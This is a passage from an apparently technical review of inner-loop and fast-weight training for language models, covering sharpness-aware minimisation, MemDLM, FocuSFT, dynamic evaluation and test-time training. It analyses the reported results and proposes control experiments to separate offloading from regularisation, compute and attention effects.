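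Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a well-known method for improving generalisation, penalises the steepness that the inner loop rewards. SAM, introduced by Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, first steps uphill, to weights with a higher loss, and then updates the original weights with the gradient measured there. The inner loop steps downhill instead, so the steepness term in its expansion has the opposite sign. SAM's penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The method reduced one image classifier's error from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent and made training more robust to wrong labels. A network generally has to memorise a wrong label to fit it, so the evidence from SAM links less memorisation to penalising steepness, rather than rewarding it as the inner loop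 does.

SAM's uphill step has a fixed length, which corresponds to penalising |∇L| without the square. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) links the squared penalty to a version of SAM whose step grows with the gradient, and describes the two as equally effective.

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, studied the squared form, L + (γ/2)|∇L|², with positive γ. They estimated the penalty's gradient from how ∇L changes after a short step uphill or downhill. Uphill steps gave better accuracy, and the best results occurred near the setting that matches SAM, where γ equals the step size. A first-order inner loop is the downhill version with γ equal to minus the step size, so it falls outside the positive range they studied.

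Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, tried rewarding steepness, using the gradient norm rather than its square. Their networks failed to converge in every trial, even when they capped the size of the gradients. MemDLM trains without such failures, possibly because its steepness term is squared. The effect of the squared term shrinks with the gradient, so if the inner step is small enough, it stays weaker than the loss near a minimum. Without the square, the effect stays strong as the gradient vanishes and can drive the weights away from the minimum.

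Large inner steps are risky even with the square. In the two-part example, an inner rate of 1.5 would turn the error of 4 into −2, and the first-order gradient would move the slow weights away from the target. The exact gradient has another factor of −0.5, which restores the right direction.

Plain gradient descent already slightly disfavours steepness, because its finite step size implicitly penalises large gradients, as Barrett and Dherin showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). According to *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), gradient descent at a learning rate ε follows the smooth path for the loss L + (ε/4)|∇L|². An inner loop at the same rate would outweigh this penalty, since its reward for large gradients is twice as large. But the formula applies only to plain gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) proves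 that Adam's corresponding term involves roughly the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and typically hinders the reduction of that sum. The contrast between the inner loop's reward and gradient descent's penalty is therefore only suggestive for models trained with AdamW, such as MemDLM.

### Different batches in the two loops

If the two losses come from different batches, the outer loop rewards agreement between their gradients, as Nichol and colleagues found. On average, the inner product of the two gradients takes the place of |∇L|²:

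L − (η/2) g1·g2

In the two-part example, using the same batch twice gives an inner product of 4² + 2² = 20, and the peculiar error contributes 4 of that. Two batches with the same shared error but unrelated peculiar errors give 16, all from the shared error. Using different batches therefore rewards learning that carries over from one to the other, while repeating a batch also rewards the ability to learn its peculiarities quickly. With several small inner steps, the reward grows in proportion to the number of steps.

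Nichol and colleagues also tested what happens when the batches overlap, using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained with first-order MAML, which updates the slow weights with the gradient from the last batch of each inner loop. When the batches cycled through one pool of images, the method did well with up to four batches but got worse from the fifth, when the last batch began to repeat earlier images. Keeping separate images for the last batch prevented the decline.

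A lower effective learning rate doesn't seem to explain this, because results with overlapping batches were equally poor at every outer step size the researchers tried. They suggest instead that after a few steps on an image, its gradient contains little useful information about it. If so, the first half of the offloading argument is right, because what the inner loop absorbs largely vanishes from the outer gradient. But the slow weights lost information they needed because the absorption wasn't selective.

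### Training on the answers

In many language-model methods, the inner and outer loops overlap by design. MemDLM's second inner step trains on the masked words that the outer loss then scores. In FocuSFT, both loops minimise the next-token loss on the same response, using the same attention pattern. Pei and colleagues call the inner loop a preview of the outer loop, and argue that the match keeps the fast weights compatible with the outer objective.

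A low training loss is then partly a direct result of the inner loop's updates. If the inner loop raises the probability of a response token from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.69 before the slow weights have changed. When Pei and colleagues gave MemDLM's inner loop more steps, the model's training loss kept falling, but its score on a long-context test got worse.

Tandon and colleagues avoid the overlap by having the model predict each chunk before the fast weights train on it. They argue that the loss is comparable with that of a model without an inner loop, because the fast weights have not yet trained on the token being predicted. They also checked whether their changes to the architecture helped without any updates, by making the chunk as long as the whole context so that the model makes all its predictions before it can learn from any of them. Its loss was 2.825,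 almost the same as the standard transformer's 2.827.

Because the model predicts each chunk before the fast weights train on it, the fast weights can reduce the error only on details the chunk shares with earlier ones. Suppose two chunks each have an error of 4 on a detail they share and an error of 2 on a detail unique to that chunk. An inner step on the first chunk reduces the second chunk's error on the shared detail to 0.4 but leaves its error on the unique detail at 2. On the second chunk, the slow weights then get five times as much gradient for the unique detail as for the shared one, whereas without an inner loop they would get half as much.

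This design can therefore hinder the offloading of details that appear only once. The engineer's name on page 3 has its full effect on the slow weights because the fast weights haven't been trained on it yet. If the name appeared again on page 30, the fast weights could reduce the error there. They can also learn anything that recurs within a document, such as its subject or grading convention, even if no other document shares it.

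Tandon and colleagues instead suggest that the slow weights need to suit only the present chunk, because later updates will prepare the fast weights for the chunks that follow. They use this to explain why their model predicts early tokens better even before its first update. On this account, the slow weights have fewer possible futures to cover, but they may not store fewer details of the training text.

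### Other explanations for a gain

MemDLM did better than its baseline on long-context tests even with the inner loop switched off. Pei and colleagues say this is because training freed the base model from having to preserve everything in attention. But if fast weights hold part of the context during training, the attention layers get less practice at holding it, and should do worse at test time, when they have to hold it alone. Mechanisms other than offloading could account for the gain more easily.

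One possible reason is regularisation. The inner loop moves the point at which the outer loop computes its gradient, and this shift might improve generalisation whatever the fast weights contain. An experimenter could test this by adapting the fast weights to an unrelated document, with steps of the same size. Any gain that remained would not depend on absorbing the details of the current text.

A second possible explanation is a richer training signal, which Pei and colleagues consider part of the answer. A masked language model generates text by starting with every word hidden and filling in a few at a time, but ordinary training shows it each passage at only one stage of this process. MemDLM's inner loop adds a stage with more words hidden. Because the outer gradient is first-order, this extra stage can influence the slow weights only through the adapted fast weights. The expansion shows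 that this influence favours slow weights for which the inner and outer gradients point the same way, so that practice at the harder stage also helps at the easier one. Training an ordinary model on both stages without fast weights would test this explanation. If that model gained as much as MemDLM, the extra practice would be enough to explain the gain.

Pei and colleagues propose a third mechanism for FocuSFT, based on attention. In ordinary fine-tuning on long texts, much of the attention goes to a few tokens, especially the first ones, because of their position rather than their meaning. The gradient then reflects little of the relevant text. They argue that the fast weights shift attention towards relevant content, so the slow weights learn from a better signal. This is almost the opposite of offloading, since the slow weights would learn more from the context.

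FocuSFT also lets tokens in the context attend to later tokens, and Pei and colleagues credit this change with removing the concentration of attention on the first tokens. Their attention measurements therefore don't isolate the effect of the inner loop. They did separate the effects on accuracy, by training models with the inner loop alone, the attention change alone, both and neither. To isolate the role of attention, an experimenter could calculate the attention weights without the fast weights and keep them fixed during the outer pass. The fast weights could then change the predictions but not where the model attends. If the gain disappeared, changed attention would be the likely cause.

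The last explanation is extra compute. For the same number of outer steps, MemDLM took 2.1 times as long to train as its baseline, and FocuSFT took 1.71 times as long. SAM has a similar problem because it needs two backward passes per update, so Foret and colleagues also trained the ordinary models for twice as many passes through the data and reported the better of the two results. Longer training generally helped little, though it helped some models. The same control would be useful when testing an inner loop, ideally with several learning rates for the ordinary model, since an inner loop that absorbs every error equally can have the same effect as a lower learning rate.

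A direct test of offloading could compare details within a single model. Each training document would contain its own random reference number. The outer loss would score all the numbers, but the inner loss would skip them in half of the documents. Both halves would share the same slow weights, optimiser and training time, and nearly the same displacement and attention. After training, the experimenter would reset the fast weights and measure the probability the model assigns to each number given the text before it.

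If offloading works, and the inner loop did learn the numbers it trained on, the slow weights should give more probability to the numbers it skipped. If they give both groups the same probability, the inner loop hasn't reduced what they store. Even if the groups differ, the absorption was selective only if the model also stores fewer of the numbers its inner loop trained on than an ordinary model with the same loss on new documents.

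## What happens if the fast weights are used in training and then discarded?

An inner loop could improve the slow weights even if it never runs again after training. To test this, an experimenter can fine-tune a model with an inner loop, discard the fast weights, and compare it with the same model fine-tuned normally. Pei and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei, made this comparison twice in 2026, with MemDLM in March and FocuSFT in May. Both times, the model trained with an inner loop was better at finding and combining facts in a long text, even though it read the text without fast weights.

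### Filling in a masked response

MemDLM trains masked diffusion language models, which start with every token of a response hidden and fill in a few each round. In each round, the model predicts all the hidden tokens but keeps only the most probable predictions. Each token can attend to tokens on both sides, whereas in a left-to-right model it can attend only to earlier ones.

For each finished text used in training, the software draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model predicts all the hidden tokens in one pass, and the training loss is the sum of their losses. A common weighting multiplies the sum by 1/t, so that heavily masked texts don't dominate because they have more tokens to predict.

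In this exercise, every visible word of the response is correct. When the model writes its own response, it may put "south pier" in the first round where the bridge report has "north pier", and then fill the remaining blanks around that mistake. To measure how much this matters, Pei and colleagues computed the loss on a partly filled response twice, once with the correct words visible and once with words the model had chosen, and divided the second loss by the first. The ratio rose steeply as generation went on for an ordinary fine-tuned model. It rose much less for a MemDLM model with the inner loop switched off, and even less with the inner loop on.

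Pei and colleagues present the inner loop as a simulation of these rounds, but both inner steps use the correct text with some words hidden, so the model never trains on its own mistakes. The improvement probably arises less directly, because a model that predicts better for any reason makes fewer early mistakes that could lead to later ones.

### How MemDLM trains

By default, the first of MemDLM's two inner steps hides one and a half times as many response tokens as the outer loss does. If the outer loss hides four words of a ten-word response, the first step trains the fast weights on about six words, including those four. The second step trains them on the same four again.

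Pei and colleagues froze the pretrained model in a compressed four-bit form and added two rank-32 LoRA adapters. The first stays after training, so it belongs to the slow weights, and AdamW updates it at a learning rate of 0.00002. The second holds the fast weights, which plain gradient descent updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

Pei and colleagues experimented with two pretrained models, LLaDA2.1-mini and LLaDA-MoE. LLaDA-MoE has about seven billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for any one token. The training data was LongAlpaca, a collection of instructions and answers designed to teach models to use long texts. They kept only sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. Training ran for 960 steps with two sequences on each of eight processors, or five passes over about 3,000 examples. The baseline model trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but without an inner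 loop.

### Scores without the fast weights

Most of the tests hide facts in long stretches of irrelevant text. RULER is a set of artificial tests, and its variable-tracking task scatters a chain of assignments through the text (one variable gets a value, another copies it, and so on) and asks where the chain ends. BABILong scatters the sentences of a short story through a long document and asks questions that may require combining several of them. These are the scores for LLaDA-MoE, in per cent, with text lengths in thousands of tokens:

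| Test | Length | Ordinary fine-tuning | MemDLM, inner loop in training only | MemDLM, inner loop in training and at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking | 8K | 78.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Variable tracking | 16K | 52.6 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| Variable tracking | 32K | 9.5 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| BABILong | 8K | 41.8 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| BABILong | 16K | 19.2 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| BABILong | 32K | 6.8 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

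At 8,000 tokens, training with the inner loop added 16 points on variable tracking, and running the loop again at test time added only one more. On BABILong the gains were 3.8 and 1.4 points. LLaDA2.1 showed the same pattern. Its variable tracking score at 8,000 tokens rose from 43.7 to 59.2 with training and then to 60.7 with test-time adaptation, while its BABILong score rose from 47.4 to 55.0 and then to 57.0. Test-time adaptation helped more than training on one RULER task, which asks for the most common words in a text. At 4,000 tokens, LLaDA-MoE gained 6.6 points on that task from training and another 8.0 from adapting at test time.

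The gains depend heavily on how difficult the test is for the baseline. On variable tracking at 4,000 tokens, LLaDA-MoE already scored 99.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, so an inner loop could hardly improve it. Beyond 8,000 tokens, the longest context LLaDA-MoE was built for, all versions did badly and the differences between them mostly shrank to a few points. Finding common words was again an exception: training with the inner loop raised that score from 44.2 to 54.3 per cent at 16,000 tokens.

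Pei and colleagues also used LongBench, a set of more realistic tasks such as answering questions and summarising. Training with the inner loop improved all twelve scores, but very unevenly. The score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with accompanying passages, rose from 55.3 to 87.7, and the score on a Chinese passage-retrieval task rose by 11.8 points. The other ten gains ranged from 0.06 to 4.0 points. The score on 2WikiQA, another question-answering task, rose by only 0.6, so better reading alone is unlikely to explain the 32-point jump on TriviaQA. The ordinary fine-tuned model may, for example, have learned to give answers in a form that the scoring program rejected.

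Ordinary fine-tuning made LLaDA-MoE worse than the untuned model on texts of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, although it helped on longer ones. MemDLM beat the untuned model at every length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, so part of its lead over ordinary fine-tuning at short lengths comes from avoiding this harm. Ordinary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer passes might have avoided some of it too.

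### Stronger inner loops work worse

Pei and colleagues tested each of more than twenty versions of the inner loop on LLaDA-MoE, using BABILong at 1,000 tokens. The baseline scored 0.538 and the default version of MemDLM scored 0.684.

| Inner loop | Score | Training time (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.538 | 1.0 |
| MLPs in last 5% of layers | 0.616 | 2.0 |
| MLPs in last 10% of layers (default) | 0.684 | 2.1 |
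| MLPs in last 25% of layers | 0.626 | 2.3 |
| MLPs in last 50% of layers | 0.574 | 2.8 |
| MLPs and attention in last 10% of layers | 0.648 | 2.1 |
| All parameters | 0.602 | 3.6 |
| Default layers, only the second inner step | 0.646 | 1.6 |
| Default layers, four inner steps | 0.590 | 3.1 |

Adapting every parameter gave the lowest training loss of all the choices of layers, yet the finished model was 8 points worse than with the default. Extra inner steps had a similar effect, with three steps scoring 0.644 and four 0.590 while the training loss kept falling. Because the two loops share their targets, a stronger inner loop lowers the training loss whether or not the slow weights improve. (A low inner loss is also a poor guide to quality in models that use key-value binding.)

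Some of the differences in the table are unreliable. The scores are all multiples of 0.002, as they would be on a test of 500 questions, which would give a standard error of about 2 points. Scores also seem to vary between training runs. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each inner step, gave scores of 0.630, 0.684 and 0.640 at limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and no clipping gave 0.682. It's hard to see why a loose limit should do worse than both a tighter limit and none, so differences of 4 or 5 points may be chance. Adapting all parameters or taking four steps lowered the score by more than that, and the default version's lead over the baseline is also larger, at 14.6 points.

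Every version of the inner loop beat the baseline, including several that Pei and colleagues expected to be worse. One group used distillation, training the fast weights to match the outputs or internal states of the same model when it can see more of the response, and scored between 0.572 and 0.660. A version whose inner steps didn't lead up to the passage used by the outer loss scored 0.604. Something these inner loops all share therefore seems to help, even when they store less useful information in the fast weights.

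The version with only the second inner step shows the model the same masked passage as the outer loss, with no additional stage of masking, and still achieves 10.8 points of the 14.6-point gain on this test. Practice at a harder stage of generation can therefore account for only a minor part of this gain. The remaining explanations include offloading, regularisation from shifting the point where the outer gradient is measured, and the extra computation.

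### FocuSFT: the same idea in a left-to-right model

FocuSFT uses an inner loop to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. Pei and colleagues trained it for five passes over 3,000 multi-turn tool-use conversations of up to 4,096 tokens each. At each training step, two inner steps train a rank-32 adapter on the MLPs in the top ten of the 28 layers. The finished model generates text normally, without the adapter.

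The table gives BABILong scores in per cent for each combination of the inner loop and FocuSFT's other change, two-way attention among the tokens of the context. In one further row, the full method takes a gradient step on the input at test time:

| Training | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
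| Inner loop only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |
| Both, adapted again at test time | 83.4 | 71.6 | 53.4 | 41.6 |

The inner loop alone added 12.2 points at 4,000 tokens and 5.8 at 32,000. Two-way attention alone made the model worse at shorter lengths, probably because the model had to read with one-way attention at test time. Adding it to the inner loop helped a little, and by 3.8 points at 32,000 tokens. The comparison between the first and third rows is the cleanest evidence in either paper, because the two models have the same data and attention pattern, and both read the test without fast weights.

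The improvement was largest on questions that require several facts. At 4,000 tokens, the full method raised the score on two-fact questions from 51 to 77 per cent and on questions about the order of events from 53 to 84. The score on single-fact questions rose only from 78 to 84, and at 16,000 tokens it fell from 57 to 52. The slow weights seem to have become better at connecting facts that attention had already found, since better recall of individual details would not produce this pattern.

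On RULER, the inner loop helped only with the longest texts. Averaged over three tasks at 16,000 tokens, ordinary fine-tuning scored 87.3 per cent, the inner loop alone 90.3 and the full method 90.4. At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the inner loop alone scored slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning. The full method also raised the average LongBench score from 15.0 to 17.4. It raised accuracy from 15.6 to 19.4 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems that the model could use tools to solve.

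As with MemDLM, a moderate inner loop worked best. Scores peaked when 35 per cent of the layers adapted, and fell markedly with a third inner step. Pei and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and conclude that the fast weights should hold "a rough context sketch rather than memorize the sample". These results fit selective absorption better than the simplest form of the offloading argument, in which the base model benefits more as the fast weights absorb more.

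### Did the fast weights change attention?

Pei and colleagues attribute the gain to better attention. In a training sample of 4,096 tokens, the ordinary model gave 30.1 per cent of its attention to the first five tokens and 13.5 per cent to the contents of the context. With FocuSFT, those shares were 0.06 per cent and 41.4 per cent. But these measurements come from a single sample, and they also reflect the switch to two-way attention.

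A further difficulty is that the adapters are in the top ten layers, so within one pass they can't affect attention in any lower layer. Yet attention to the first tokens almost vanished in all 28 layers, and the detailed attention maps come from layer 14, below every adapter. At that depth, the change must come from the two-way attention or from what the slow weights had learned.

Accuracy doesn't follow these attention figures closely either. Two-way attention is the part of the method that should remove the concentration on the first tokens, but on its own it lowered the BABILong scores. The inner loop achieved most of the gain with ordinary one-way attention. To test the proposed mechanism, an experimenter could take the model trained with the inner loop alone and measure its attention while it processes new texts without its fast weights.

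MemDLM's fast weights are even closer to the output, in the last tenth of the layers, so almost all the model's attention layers run before the fast weights have any effect. The fast weights can change how the model turns the information gathered by attention into words, but they can't do much of the gathering. This makes it less likely that, as Pei and colleagues propose, the fast weights meant the attention layers didn't have to hold the context during training.

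### Adapting again at test time

Neither MemDLM nor FocuSFT shows much sign that the slow weights came to rely on fast weights to hold the context. If they had, the finished model should do worse without the fast weights and recover when the inner loop runs again. MemDLM's slow weights beat the baseline without fast weights, and FocuSFT did slightly worse when it adapted again, losing between 1.0 and 4.2 points.

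Adapting at test time usually improves MemDLM's scores only slightly, but it improves all 38 that Pei and colleagues report with and without the step, across both models and every length. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although many of the scores come from the same two trained models. Adapting at test time lowers FocuSFT's scores at all four lengths, but most of the differences are within the sampling error for 500 questions.

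Several things could explain why the results go in opposite directions. MemDLM hides a fifth of the words in the prompt and trains the fast weights to restore them, much as it restores words in a response during training. (Hiding up to four-fifths made little difference.) FocuSFT takes only one step on the input, whereas in training it took two on the response. Pei and colleagues suggest that FocuSFT's slow weights have already absorbed the benefit of the inner loop, but then the extra step should make no difference rather than hurt performance. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why MemDLM's slow weights would not have absorbed the benefit as fully.

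MemDLM's comparison also lacks a model trained in the ordinary way and adapted only at test time, so it's unclear whether the extra points at test time depend on training with the inner loop. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, took gradient steps on long documents with models that had no such training. The steps changed MLP weights in the last quarter of the layers and reduced loss by 8 per cent in one masked diffusion model and by 17 to 20 per cent in the other.

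Lower loss didn't improve retrieval, though Saka tested retrieval only on left-to-right models. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several passages, Qwen3-4B scored 0.31 with the passages in its prompt, and the same after first taking gradient steps on them. Saka's explanation is that steps on late MLP layers shift the output towards the vocabulary and style of the text, without linking particular questions to particular answers. MemDLM's test-time gains on retrieval may therefore depend on its training. If the same is true during training, MemDLM's fast weights may absorb mostly the wording and style of a response, rather than individual facts.

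### Other training aids that come off afterwards

A temporary addition can help a network learn even if it stores nothing on the network's behalf. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) gives an example from recurrent networks that keep their memory in a matrix. During training, the network reads from an adjusted version of the matrix in which all directions have similar strength. Of nine networks that learned a recall task this way, seven could still do it without the adjustment, although average accuracy fell from 97 to 88 per cent. Among networks that had failed to learn the task, adding the adjustment did not enable any of the twelve performing at chance to do it.

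The adjustment made the task easier to learn, but the ability was in the slow weights. MemDLM and FocuSFT might work similarly, with the inner loop helping the slow weights reach a better solution that works without it. The recurrent networks did better when the experimenters phased the adjustment out over the last 30 per cent of training. Twelve of sixteen networks then finished with an average accuracy of 98.4 per cent and no adjustment. Phasing out the inner loop would be simple to test in MemDLM. If the slow weights have come to rely on the fast weights even slightly, the final stretch of training would give them time to adapt.

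MemDLM's faster training doesn't prove that offloading happens either, because masked diffusion models can learn faster without any inner loop. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces their slow learning partly to a bias towards nearby context. Choosing moderate masking rates more often and extreme ones less often consistently sped up training and improved performance on several tasks.

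An experiment with pretraining gives a stronger reason to be wary of training loss. In *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025) alternated ordinary next-token training with small tasks. Each task used 32 words, with four sentences per word in which that word was hidden. An inner loop trained a small output network to identify the missing word, and a first-order outer step then updated the whole model using new sentences. The experimenters trained four models, with between 11 million and 570 million parameters, for 6,000 steps each, and discarded the output network after pretraining.

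The models reached the training loss of ordinary models 1.3 to 1.6 times sooner, but only the smallest became better at predicting new text, with its perplexity falling from 787 to 422. Perplexity rose from 80 to 114 for the next model up and from 50 to 67 for the largest, and hardly changed for the one between them. If the reported training loss includes the word tasks, part of its fall would be automatic, because even random guessing among 32 words gives a loss of 3.47, which is lower than the largest ordinary model's 3.69.

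After further training to recognise names of people, places and organisations, the larger models scored 2 to 3 points higher than ordinary models. As with MemDLM, the inner loop's benefit remained after the fast weights were discarded. *Pico* (2025), which describes the software used for this work, reports that the same kind of training improved perplexity on the same collection of text by 4 to 15 per cent. This contradicts the results of Africa and colleagues for all but the smallest model, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

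### Compute, tuning and scale

Neither MemDLM's baseline nor FocuSFT's received the extra computation that an inner loop needs. Training the baseline for longer might not be a fair control, since ordinary fine-tuning had already made LLaDA-MoE worse on short texts and more steps could make it worse still. For a masked diffusion model, a better control would use the extra computation to mask each example in two or three different ways at every step and average the gradients. This would make the training signal less noisy without adding steps.

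The choice of settings also favours the inner loop. Pei and colleagues compared more than twenty versions of it using BABILong, then reported results on longer BABILong texts, but they reported only one configuration of the baseline. A few points of the selected version's score may be due to luck. Luck can't explain the whole gain, because even the worst version beat the baseline, but the gap might have been smaller if the baseline's learning rate and training length had been chosen as carefully.

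Both experiments are small. LLaDA-MoE trained for less than an hour with the inner loop, and LLaDA2.1 for about three and a half hours. The listed settings for FocuSFT include only one random seed. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that they used one family of models and one set of 3,000 samples, and that larger models and datasets might behave differently. No other group appears to have published a replication of either method by early December 2026.

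Neither experiment measured how much training text the slow weights had stored. The data would have suited such a test, because both models saw about 3,000 responses five times each. An experimenter could turn off the inner loop, give each finished model the start of a training response and measure the probability of the rest, then do the same with responses the model had never seen. A smaller gap between the two probabilities after training with the inner loop than after ordinary fine-tuning would be evidence that the slow weights had stored less of the text. The reported scores do not show whether the gap would be smaller, equal or larger.

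## What happens if the inner loop also runs at test time?

Researchers were updating language models at test time long before they trained models to be updated that way. Mikolov and colleagues did so in 2010, and Krause and colleagues developed the technique further in 2018 under the name dynamic evaluation. The model predicts a stretch of text, takes a gradient step on its errors, and predicts the next stretch with the changed weights. A step that would have improved predictions on the last paragraph tends to improve them on the next one too, because names, subject and style carry over. Melis ran inner steps of this kind at test time.

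Dynamic evaluation is slow because every stretch of text needs an extra forward and backward pass through the whole network. Clark and colleagues put the extra compute at over 200 per cent. There is also a mismatch between training and use, because ordinary training optimises weights to predict well as they stand, not to improve quickly after a gradient step.

*GradLev* (2026), a paper on running such updates for many tokens at once, puts dynamic evaluation and its successors into one formula. If θ(t) are the parameters that predict the token after position t, and ℓ(t) is the loss on that prediction, then

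θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), ∇ℓ(t)(θ(t)))

where U is the update rule, such as a plain gradient step. Dynamic evaluation applies U to a starting point θ(0) that training chose without it. The later methods choose θ(0) to minimise the average of ℓ(t)(θ(t)), which is the loss with the updates included. They can also learn parts of U, such as the step size.

### Gradient steps as attention

Clark and colleagues at Google removed the mismatch between training and test time with Fast Weight Layers, small adaptable layers above a transformer's last attention layer. They included the updates in training, which the form of the gradient made practical.

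A token's gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input v(i) and the error vector g(i) at its output. By the chain rule, its entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v(i) times the b-th number of g(i), which makes the gradient an outer product, v(i)ᵀg(i). Multiplying a new input v′ by this matrix gives

v′ (v(i)ᵀ g(i)) = (v′·v(i)) g(i)

The bracket on the right is a single number that measures how similar the new input is to the old one. For example, let v(i) be (1, 2) and g(i) be (0.5, −0.5). The gradient matrix then has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1), and multiplying v′ = (2, 1) by it gives (2, −2). Computing the similarity first is shorter and gives the same result, since the similarity is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and 4 times g(i) is (2, −2). With a step size of 0.1, the layer's output moves by (−0.2, 0.2), in the direction that would have reduced the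 earlier error.

Adding up these terms over all earlier tokens gives linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, with the new input as the query. The values are the earlier error vectors, rather than the output of a learned matrix as in an ordinary attention layer. For 1,000 tokens and a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, storing the full gradient matrices would take a billion numbers, while storing the input and error vectors takes two million.

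Clark and colleagues tested the layers on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They added one layer to Transformer-XL, a published model with 257 million parameters, and trained the result for another 20,000 steps. Perplexity on the test articles fell from 18.1 to 16.6. Dynamic evaluation of the same model reached 16.4 but processed only 510 tokens per second, compared with 1,340 with the new layer and 1,575 with no updates.

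The more informative experiment varied when the updates ran. These are perplexities on the development articles, for Transformer-XL and for a smaller transformer with sparse attention:

| Updates | Sparse transformer | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 17.3 |
| Added layer, at test time only | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| Added layer, in training and at test time | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Every parameter, at test time only (dynamic evaluation) | 22.4 | 15.8 |

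For the sparse transformer, updating the added layer only at test time gave 1.0 of the 2.7 points of improvement, and the rest required training with the updates. The test-time-only version used one hand-tuned step size for all its matrices, which may account for a little of the gap. The outer loop made a few adaptable weights about as useful as a whole adaptable network. Clark and colleagues didn't report how the model trained with updates performs when they are switched off, so we can't tell from the table whether the slow weights also improved on their own, as they did in MemDLM and FocuSFT.

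The layer helped most with rare words, words late in long documents, and words that had already appeared. It made predictions slightly worse the first time a word appeared in a text, but the gains outweighed this loss because about 70 per cent of the tokens in WikiText-103 are repeats. A version that could adapt only the general preference for each word left the sparse transformer's perplexity at 25.0, so simple copying doesn't explain the gain.

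The deficit on first appearances could come from the updates. A gradient step raises the score of the word that occurred and lowers the scores of the words that didn't, so a word that hasn't yet appeared loses a little probability each time. Alternatively, the slow weights may have come to store less about words not yet seen in the document. Measuring the loss on first appearances again with the updates switched off would distinguish the two explanations. If the deficit disappears, the updates caused it.

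Clark and colleagues found that their layer helped less in their first trials with bigger models, and they thought it unlikely that such a layer would substantially improve a model the size of GPT-3.

### From a toy model to 128,000 tokens

In December 2025, Tandon and colleagues returned to the idea with larger models and much longer texts. They call their method TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training) because both loops minimise next-token loss. They developed it from the toy transformer without attention, which can store information about earlier tokens only through gradient steps.

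They trained this toy model in two ways, on texts of 128 tokens. The end-to-end objective is the average loss with the updates included, so the model predicts token t with the weights W(t−1) that the earlier tokens have produced. The naive objective ignores the updates and uses the starting weights W(0) throughout:

(1/T) [ℓ(1)(W(0)) + ℓ(2)(W(0)) + … + ℓ(T)(W(0))]

Both versions took the same kind of gradient steps at test time. The naive version, dynamic evaluation, did only slightly better than the toy model with no updates. The end-to-end version did almost as well as a transformer with full attention, and its loss kept falling as it processed more of the text.

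This difference is far larger than the one Clark and colleagues found between their two kinds of training, and dynamic evaluation did well in their tests. Transformer-XL already had attention to carry information forward, so the gradient steps only had to adapt the model to an article's subject and style. In the toy model, the gradient steps are the only way for one token to affect a prediction several tokens later, and ordinary training does nothing to prepare the weights for this.

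The full-size model combines the updates with attention over the last 8,000 tokens. It predicts 1,000 tokens with its current weights, takes one gradient step on the adaptable MLPs, and then moves on to the next 1,000.

When the model generates text, it works like an ordinary transformer until it has produced 1,000 tokens, and then takes a gradient step on them.

Tandon and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. The largest was trained on 164 billion tokens of web text in sequences of 8,000 tokens, then on books with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. With only the 8,000-token window and no updates, the model fell further behind full attention as the context grew. So did Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two recurrent designs that compress the past into a fixed-size memory. With the updates, the model stayed ahead of full attention by about the same margin at every length.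 However, it can't retrieve an arbitrary string from outside the window, as full attention can.

The updates also help when attention already covers the whole text. Tandon and colleagues report that TTT-E2E lowered the loss by 0.018 in a 760-million-parameter model whose attention window covered its full 8,000-token context, although the losses they list (2.827 and 2.805) imply 0.022. Either figure means that perplexity fell by about 2 per cent. Other choices can matter nearly as much. Switching to a newer tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, increased the 3-billion-parameter model's advantage by about 0.01.

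The advantage over full attention shrank as the models grew to 760 million parameters, as Clark and colleagues' experience would suggest. Beyond that size, it nearly levelled off. It also shrank with more training data, up to about 48 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues expect the advantage to hold in larger models. In their trials, placing the adaptable layers between attention layers, rather than on top of the network as Clark and colleagues did, was critical for keeping the gain on larger models. The experiments stop at 3 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the advantage holds in models many times that size.

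Reading a text of 128,000 tokens was 2.7 times faster than with full attention, because the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Training was 3.4 times slower than with full attention at 8,000 tokens and 1.2 times faster at 128,000. The slowdown at 8,000 tokens matters more, since most training uses short contexts. Part of the slowdown comes from computing the exact outer gradient, because the standard fast software for attention can't compute gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary pretrained transformer and adding the inner loop only for the last part of training, but they haven't tried it.

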